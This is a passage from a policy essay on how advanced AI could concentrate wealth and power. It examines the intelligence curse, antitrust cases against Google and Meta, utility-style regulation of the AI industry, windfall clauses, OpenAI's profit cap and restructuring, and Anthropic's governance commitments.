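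A fall in labour's share of world income would benefit capital owners in general, not just one AI developer. If that share fell by 20 percentage points, owners would gain $24 trillion a year at the world economy's current size. A developer with 1% of the world's capital would receive $240 billion of that if gains were proportional to holdings. This would exceed the corporate profit record of about $160 billion, but it is only 0.2% of gross world product. Landowners, power companies, chipmakers and retailers would take much of the rest.

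Competition among these owners would stop any one of them from dictating terms to the others. It would give less protection to people who had only their labour to sell, because having many employers to choose from helps a worker only if at least one of them needs the work done.

### The intelligence curse

Without bargaining power at work, people would depend more on governments to give them a share of the income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments might lose interest in providing it. States invest in schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because they need skilled staff. If AI brought in the money instead, both would have less reason to invest in people.

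The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil or minerals has less need for citizens with income to tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In their view, the curse would be taking hold if rich countries came to rely on AI companies about as much as these two rely on oil.

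But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, saved much of the money in a public fund.

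*The Intelligence Curse* also compares Norway with the Congo, but a reader of the LessWrong version fairly objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show what institutions achieved. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is still enough to show that resource income alone doesn't decide how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear, and that AI, unlike oil, won't run out, so governments won't be forced to develop other industries.

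Owners might still need customers. A company that sells subscriptions to the public would lose revenue if the public lost its wages, and so would a developer whose business customers serve ordinary households. Drago and Laine argue that the economy could reorganise around what owners want, with companies selling land, energy, computing and robots to one another. A rich owner could pay to colonise Mars without selling anything to the public. This is possible once machines can do nearly everything, but many of today's most valuable companies would lose their main market before then. Their owners would therefore have a strong reason to support payments to people without jobs.

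*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, follows this argument to its worst outcome, which it describes as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic. Industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, and their elites also needed educated workers and large armies. If AI and robots removed those needs, elites could undo public education and refuse to support a basic income. People might also stop learning skills in which they couldn't compete with AI, which would make them less productive and easier to replace. Both could happen even if the leading AI companies had no protection from competitors.

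These arguments are weakest where they assume that political power follows economic usefulness. Retired people can't strike, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions because they vote. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become easier after automation, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and because taxing inherited capital seems less unfair than taxing wages. They also point out that people who aren't needed to run an economy can still have power if they can disrupt it. But today's pensioners depend on taxes from workers who also vote, and Trammell and Patel expect capital to move to low-tax countries even more readily once it no longer needs local labour.

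Much may therefore depend on how strong democratic institutions are before automation arrives. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

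## Antitrust law and utility regulation

Democracies already have laws that limit private economic power. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, restricts how companies treat their rivals and when they can merge. Utility regulation goes further and sets the terms on which a company must serve its customers.

### What competition law can reach

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main antitrust law in the United States. Its first section bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Its second section bans monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

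American antitrust law doesn't prohibit a company from being large. The Supreme Court wrote in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is lawful, and that the chance to do so attracts innovative companies. As long as its lead lasted, a developer with a better training method could legally charge $70,000 for work that cost it $10,000. It could usually also refuse to sell its best model to rivals. The law therefore mostly doesn't restrict an intelligence feedback loop, which could produce the longest lead of all. It can, however, stop a leader from buying its challengers, paying distributors to shut them out, or making customers of one product take another.

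European Union law goes further by forbidding a dominant company to abuse its position. Unfairly high prices can count as abuse, although regulators rarely bring a case about prices alone. The Digital Markets Act adds ongoing duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, and regulators don't have to prove harm each time. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. The act covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models. It therefore applies more clearly to an assistant built into Android than to a model that a developer sells separately.

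### What happened to Standard Oil's owners

Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880 and still refined nearly two-thirds in 1911. Railroads had given it secret rebates, sometimes on oil that its competitors shipped. It cut prices in towns where a rival appeared, ran companies that posed as independents, and controlled the pipelines that other refiners needed. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, together with its merging dozens of companies under one New Jersey holding company, showed an intent to shut others out. The Court also ruled that only unreasonable restraints of trade are illegal, so later courts have had to examine closely how a company became dominant.

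The court ordered the holding company to give its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to what they already held. John D. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the old company, so he received about a quarter of each new one and didn't have to sell anything. In the first ten months of 1912, the shares of Standard Oil of Indiana nearly tripled in price. Rockefeller's biographer Ron Chernow puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913.

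The breakup was only one reason for this. Americans were also buying cars, which raised demand for petrol, and investors could now see how profitable each company was. But the case shows that a government can break up a company while its owners' wealth stays concentrated.

The 1911 breakup of Standard Oil did eventually divide control of its companies. At first they had the same shareholders and mostly stayed in their old territories, but they competed more as shares changed hands and managers made their own plans. The breakup also helped innovation. Before 1911, Standard Oil's New York headquarters had refused to pay for a new refining process developed by William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company. After the breakup, the Indiana company's own board approved the process, which roughly doubled the petrol that a refinery could get from a barrel of oil.

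An AI developer would in one way be easier to split than an oil company, because both successors could have a complete copy of the same model, while only one could have a given refinery. Customers would immediately have two equally good suppliers. Developing the next model would be harder, because each company would have half the chips and researchers and would have to pay for its own training.

### Google and Meta in court

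In August 2024, a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. According to the Department of Justice, Google's agreements made it the default search engine on billions of devices and in many cases barred preinstalling a competitor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that the government argued this deprived rivals of the scale they needed to improve.

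The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and perhaps its Android operating system. Judge Amit Mehta refused to order either sale in September 2025, partly because Google had not used either asset to impose the illegal restraints. Mehta also wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", according to MLex. At the first trial, in 2023, no witness had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for.

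The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) regulates Google's conduct instead. Google may still pay to be the default, but each deal must end within a year. It may not require phone manufacturers to take its AI products in order to get its app store, or pay them to keep rival AI products off their phones. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data about users' behaviour with qualified competitors, including makers of AI products, at marginal cost. While competitors build their own search engines, they can show Google's results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and the cap then falls. The framework lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

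Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the ruling lets Google extend its search monopoly into AI. She is right that Google keeps a large advantage. The $26 billion it paid for default placement in 2021 is more than half of OpenAI's current annual revenue, and few AI developers could match that, even for a one-year deal. But Google can no longer buy exclusivity, so a phone manufacturer can take its money and still install ChatGPT.

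Both sides have appealed. They asked the appeals court in Washington to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google says it competed on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The states want a complete ban on payments for default placement because they argue that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

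The case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A loss could have forced Meta to spin off both (Associated Press, 2026). In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly because it competes with YouTube and TikTok (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The FTC has appealed, and Meta points out in reply that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5% on Instagram (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026).

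The government's third attempt at a breakup failed in September 2026, when Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses, although Google had broken the law in that market too. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has won none of its three efforts to break up large technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still ahead. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found Google guilty but let it keep the means it had used to break the law. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both Google cases.

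The two judges' reluctance matters less for AI than the time the cases took. The search case took just over five years from complaint to final judgment. If the cost of training a frontier model triples every year, it grows more than 240-fold in five years. The court in the Meta case assessed the market as it stood at trial, so a company could buy a dangerous rival and win in court years later because another rival had appeared. In a market that changes as fast as AI, new competitors may make a breakup unnecessary, but a court could also mistake a brief challenge for a lasting one.

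### Partnerships, hiring deals and distribution

Regulators have mostly watched the deals between large technology companies and AI developers without stopping them. In a January 2025 report on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships, FTC staff warned that the deals could raise switching costs and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers, but didn't conclude that any of them was illegal. Two months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policies since 2019, but the authority found that the company had never gained control of OpenAI.

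Companies can use hiring deals to avoid merger review. American companies must notify the government before they buy a large block of another company's voting shares or assets, but not when they hire its staff and license its technology on a non-exclusive basis. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data supplier, in non-voting shares, and hired its chief executive. That December, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its founder in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. British regulators had already treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger in 2024, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter much.

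European authorities have acted faster on distribution. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's tools for businesses, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy, which had not yet taken full effect. The European Commission opened its own case the same month and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to impose temporary measures. That warning came about four months after Meta's announcement, whereas the Google search case took five years to reach a final judgment. Temporary orders may therefore be the form of antitrust best suited to AI, though they are more likely to stop something harmless.

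### Rules for each layer of the industry

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to set rules for the AI industry in advance instead of waiting to sue. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and propose regulating it under the law that governs railroads, telephone networks and other utilities. They argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate, because the industry's structure changes much more slowly than its technology. A model may be the best for only a few months, but the same few companies have led in chips and cloud computing for years. Waiting would also give those companies time to gain political influence and weaken any later rules.

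Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest measure is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. In 1906, Congress banned railroads from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves, so that they would have no reason to favour their own coal over someone else's. A similar rule for AI could stop cloud companies from owning models and applications. Google would have to separate its cloud business from Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to choose between renting out computers and selling AI products that run on them. They argue that such a rule is easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns.

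A milder alternative is a non-discrimination rule. A cloud company could keep its models but would have to serve rival developers on the same terms as its own, at published prices. The rule could also cover chips, data and models. An application developer could then count on access to a model even while competing with the model's owner.

Equal prices don't always produce equal competition. Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company $6 to provide, and it charges everyone $10, including its own AI division. A rival developer pays $10, but the AI division's $10 stays within the company. If the company has spare computers, the hour still costs it only $6, so it can afford to sell its AI for less than the rival can. Rate regulation, in which an official sets the price, can narrow this gap. If the regulator allowed $7, enough to cover costs and a reasonable profit, the rival's disadvantage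 would shrink from $4 to $1. Making the AI division a separate company would remove the disadvantage, but both companies would then add their own profit margins, so customers might pay more.

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose interoperability rules, which make it easier to combine or switch services. American telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers when they leave. A similar rule could require cloud companies to help customers move their data and software to a competitor. For models, they suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would reduce any advantage from having the most users, but it would probably matter less than easier switching between clouds, because user data has become less important to training.

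### Whether price control would slow progress

Goldstein and Salib argue that utility-style regulation of prices and quality would be a disaster for AI even if the industry turned out to be a natural monopoly. A regulator has to decide what a good service is and what it should cost. That is feasible for water or electricity, but leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will work next. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

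A regulator that allows only a normal return on successful projects would discourage risky ones. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion on a different method and only one method works. If the regulator lets the winner recover its $1 billion plus 10%, each company's expected return at the start is a tenth of $1.1 billion, or $110 million, which is far less than the $1 billion it would spend. The investment is worthwhile only if the winner can earn more than $10 billion. A price limit would also go out of date quickly. If costs halve every year, a limit that equals cost in January is twice the cost by the following January.

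Goldstein and Salib base their more general case on the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Innovation is greatest at an intermediate level of competition, because a company with no competitors has little reason to improve its product, while one whose competitors instantly copy everything can't earn back what it spends on research. Goldstein and Salib think today's AI industry may be close to that point, because frontier developers can earn high profits, but only until cheaper followers catch up. They conclude that the best response to a natural monopoly in AI might be to do nothing, at least for now.

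This is a convincing argument against capping the price of new frontier models, but a much less convincing one against separation or equal access. Goldstein and Salib accept that measures designed to increase competition fit their analysis better. They also deliberately exclude chips and cloud computing, which Narechania and Sitaraman consider the most concentrated layers. A government could therefore leave model prices unregulated and still require cloud companies to treat all developers equally.

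The case for doing nothing also depends on followers continuing to catch up. If the leader's advantage grew from six months to three years, its profits would no longer be a temporary reward, and it would have less reason to hurry. By then, regulation might be difficult. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may let concentration become entrenched. It recommends that governments monitor AI markets in real time, promote interoperability, and examine partnerships that could lock in users or shut out rivals.

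It makes sense for governments to move quickly to block mergers and guarantee equal access, but slowly to set prices, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If an equal-access rule for cloud companies proved unnecessary, a government could repeal it with little harm. If a government let one company buy its only close competitor, another might never emerge. A price limit on models could prevent discoveries that nobody would know they had missed.

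### Competition and safety

Competition can make developers less careful. Suppose a developer earns most of its profit from a new model before rivals match it. An extra month of safety testing uses up a sixth of that period if rivals are six months behind, and half of it if they are two months behind. Antitrust policy that brought more developers to the frontier would shorten this lead, so developers would lose a larger share of their profit by testing for longer. It would also increase the number of companies that could release a dangerous model by mistake.

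Developers can be cautious despite competition. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in July 2026 even though Anthropic and Google were close behind. A monopoly would also have dangers, since everyone would depend on one company's judgement and a flaw in its AI would affect every user. A law that required the same tests of every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure to be less cautious, because nobody would gain by skipping the tests.

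Equal-access rules conflict with safety more directly. Under a strict duty to serve all comers, Anthropic would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone or to no one, instead of limiting it to selected organisations. Utility law has always allowed some exceptions, and an exception for dangerous capabilities would be reasonable. But a developer could use it to favour its partners, so a regulator would have to decide who qualifies.

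Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to the case for slowing AI down because of its risks, but they treat it as a separate question from market power. The two questions are hard to separate when choosing a policy. Goldstein and Salib object to price regulation mainly because it would slow innovation, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might see that as a benefit. Even then, a price limit would be a crude way to slow AI down, because it would reduce spending on safety research as well as on new capabilities and would not affect developers in other countries.

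### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Developers could instead slow down together, so that none loses its place, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output like price-fixing, which is illegal whatever the motive. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this defence, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress.

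On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks weak if it rests only on those public statements. Plaintiffs have to show that companies agreed to something, not just that they expressed similar opinions, and American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown happened and that it harmed them. But private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case may make company lawyers wary of safety talks.

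Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Developers can probably already share test results or warn one another about a security flaw. In 2014, American regulators said that companies could exchange information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk, and a similar statement about AI would reassure cautious lawyers. Such guidance would not be enough for an agreement to stop training above a certain capability, like the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. Regulators could promise not to sue over the agreement, but subscribers and other private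 plaintiffs could still do so. The developers would need an exemption from Congress, or a law that imposed the limit on all of them and so made an agreement unnecessary.

An antitrust exemption could also protect a cartel. One test is whom the agreement restrains. If only the leading companies paused, followers would catch up within months and the leaders' profits would fall, so the leaders would be unlikely to propose a pause just to make money. If the agreement also kept followers from reaching the same level, it would protect the leaders' profits for as long as it lasted. A pause that works for safety would have to restrain followers too, so its market effects would be much like a cartel's. This is a good reason for a government to set the limit and decide when it ends.

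### Income, access and say

Antitrust raises the public's purchasing power mainly by lowering prices. If competition cuts a $20 monthly subscription to $10, a subscriber saves $120 a year, which would not replace a lost salary. Breaking up a developer would not give the public any of its shares. When Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, Rockefeller kept his stake through shares in the successor companies. Competition between developers also would not restore the bargaining power of workers whom none of them needed.

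These laws can do the most about access. They can keep phones open to rival assistants, stop a cloud company from withholding computing power from a competing developer, and let a business leave a supplier without losing its data. But American antitrust law usually can't make a developer sell a model it prefers to keep for itself. Forcing such a sale would take an equal-access rule, with an exception for dangerous models.

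Antitrust law and utility regulation give the public little say in a company's decisions. Competition lets people leave a company whose decisions they dislike, but this influences the company only if enough people leave and a better alternative exists. In the Google search case, the court created a committee of five experts to check that Google obeys the judgment. The committee can inspect Google's source code but has to keep what it learns confidential. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. A utility commission gives people somewhat more influence, because customers can usually object to a proposed price at a public hearing. But a commission that regulates prices leaves most decisions about what to build to the company.

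## Windfall clauses, profit caps and other promises by developers

Developers can also voluntarily limit their owners' gains. Under a windfall clause, an AI firm commits in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Such a clause requires no new law or proof of wrongdoing, and unlike antitrust, it would move money from shareholders to the public.

### From a principle to a contract

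The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed a "common good principle": people should develop machines far more intelligent than humans only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could follow this principle by letting its shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and sharing anything above it with everyone in the world. Hardly any firm expected to reach that ceiling, so the promise would cost very little.

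*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), funded in part by OpenAI, developed this suggestion into an outline for a binding contract. It proposes that firms sign before any of them has a clear prospect of a windfall, defined roughly as a yearly profit of at least 1% of gross world product. Once a firm expects such profits, signing becomes expensive for it and it will probably refuse.

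A historical example shows what can happen when a company waits until after it has profited to offer a share. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large payment for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. Nobody in the Congo could insist on the money, because the company had never promised it.

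### What a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets the payment for each level of pre-tax profit. O'Keefe and colleagues tie it to gross world product because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

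A firm with profits of 5% of gross world product would owe 0.809% of gross world product (0.01 × 0.9% + 0.20 × 4%). The table uses today's gross world product of about $120 trillion and a population of 8.3 billion.

| Profit as share of gross world product | Profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $60 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
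| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% | $117 |

At its current profit of about $260 billion a year, Nvidia would owe roughly $1.4 billion if it had signed the windfall clause. That is about 0.5% of its profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% to charity. The small early payments are meant to give the recipients practice in handling the money and to make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

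The brackets apply to each firm separately, so a monopoly would owe much more than a small group of leading firms with the same total profit. A single firm earning 3.6% of gross world product would owe about $635 billion a year, while four firms earning 0.9% each would owe about $38 billion between them. If competition kept margins as thin as Goldstein and Salib expect, none of the firms would owe anything.

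O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money. The firm would sign a contract with a separate organisation, the distributor, which would spend the payments or pass them on. They want the distributor to use money effectively, resist improper influence and have political legitimacy, perhaps through elections or a role for international organisations. But they would consider giving the firms some influence, because a firm that dislikes the arrangement won't sign. They suggest worldwide distribution as a default, but don't decide whether to distribute the money by person, by country or to the poorest first.

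### Why a company's board could sign

A board that promised to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might be accused of betraying its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there can make charitable gifts that benefit the company, for instance by improving its reputation, as long as the gifts are reasonable. For guidance on what is reasonable, courts look to the federal limit on tax deductions for charitable gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. One court approved a gift to a museum that the parties variously valued at 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

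Payments in the upper brackets could exceed those levels, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare it to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at about $100 million. The options later yielded more than $5 billion. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

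In one example of a windfall clause, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015 alone. In return, the firm might recruit more easily and face less hostility from governments.

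This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If a firm had a 10% chance of owing the same amount starting ten years after signing, the promise would cost about $170 billion by the same method, more than 260 times as much. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify that as a way to improve its reputation. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

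### Would rivals sign, and would it make them safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether competing firms would benefit from signing a windfall clause. It starts from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several firms race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each firm has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everyone's gains.

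A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much firms mind losing to each other. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if

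s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With a capability advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because some of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge, and d how much they mind the money going to those causes, on the same scale as e. The clause has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity to

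e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 40% to 72%. The leader gives away half its winnings but is still better off because it is much more likely to have any.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In their main example, with two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4. By their formulas, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23% with two firms and 39% with four. With four firms, the limit on d rises to about 0.6, so firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. Pledging the whole prize reduces the risk to zero, because winning is then worth no more to a firm than losing.

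The windfall function from 2020 would have a much smaller effect. Under it, a firm earning 5% of gross world product would give away 16% of its profit, and a pledge of that size would raise the chance of avoiding disaster in the first example only from 40% to about 46%. The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that the winner keeps its promise, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A firm that expected to survive its own mistakes would gain less from the clause.

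Requiring every firm to sign protects each from being the only one to give up profits, but it also lets a single competitor block the agreement. A leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions already has no reason to join, since it would give up profits and get no extra protection from disaster. In the model, then, firms are most willing to share a windfall when they are evenly matched. The public would most need the clause if one developer got far ahead, but that developer would then be least likely to sign.

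### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors, including Microsoft, would have different caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. As written, the cap was stronger than a windfall clause, because it took everything above the limit and could apply long before the company's profits were large relative to the world economy.

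The limits were less firm than they looked. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might change the structure. The LessWrong forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would double in about four years and become a 1,000-fold cap in about 13.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the company, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received ordinary shares. The foundation's stake was 26%, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft got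 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Whether this was a good trade for the foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but the stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. The foundation is therefore better off with the stake unless total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion, as they would in the extreme outcomes that Bostrom's proposal was meant for.

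The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion, roughly what Apple is worth now. The warrant would let the foundation recover some of what it gave up, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* criticises OpenAI for not disclosing how many shares the warrant covers.

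A tax filing valued the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing, says the foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. It approved about $1 billion more over roughly eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. The foundation's wealth is hard to spend quickly because almost all of it is in shares of a company that has not yet gone public. Still, these figures show that a large charitable stake can exist for some time before much money reaches anyone.

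### Who controls OpenAI

The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. On safety matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. These powers are stronger than any that a windfall clause would give a recipient.

But at the time of the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI agreed only that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company. Employees forced the board to reverse its 2023 removal of Sam Altman within days. The removal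 is arguably a counterexample to Weissman's claim, but the reversal supports his broader point, since a right to dismiss directors is worth little if it can't be used in practice.

The foundation's board can also give up the special shares that carry its control. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), it must give the state at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the company's mission. The notice allows the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement does not include a power to veto either change. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought a private challenge accusing Altman of abandoning the company's original mission, but he lost in court (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

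### What Anthropic has promised

No frontier developer has announced that it has signed a windfall clause. When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, Altman wrote that AI should be broadly distributed rather than controlled by a few companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). This aspiration doesn't oblige OpenAI to share anything.

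Anthropic's main restraint on its owners is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees can elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. Because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, they can back decisions that cost shareholders money. But the trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

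Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If each owned 1% of a company worth $1.3 trillion, their gifts would total about $73 billion, or less than 6% of the company. The pledge does not bind other shareholders. The founders can also choose the causes and the timing, and giving away their shares would not remove them from their jobs.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values it tries to train into its Claude models. One is that Claude should refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate economic, military or political control. If the training worked, this could matter more than any promise about money, because a company whose AI systems did most of its work would still depend on workers who could refuse an order, as human employees can. But Anthropic writes the constitution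 and can revise it, and applies it to its general-access models but not necessarily to every specialised one. Ordinary profit-making is also legitimate, so a company could become very rich within the law without violating the constitution.

### Ways around a promise

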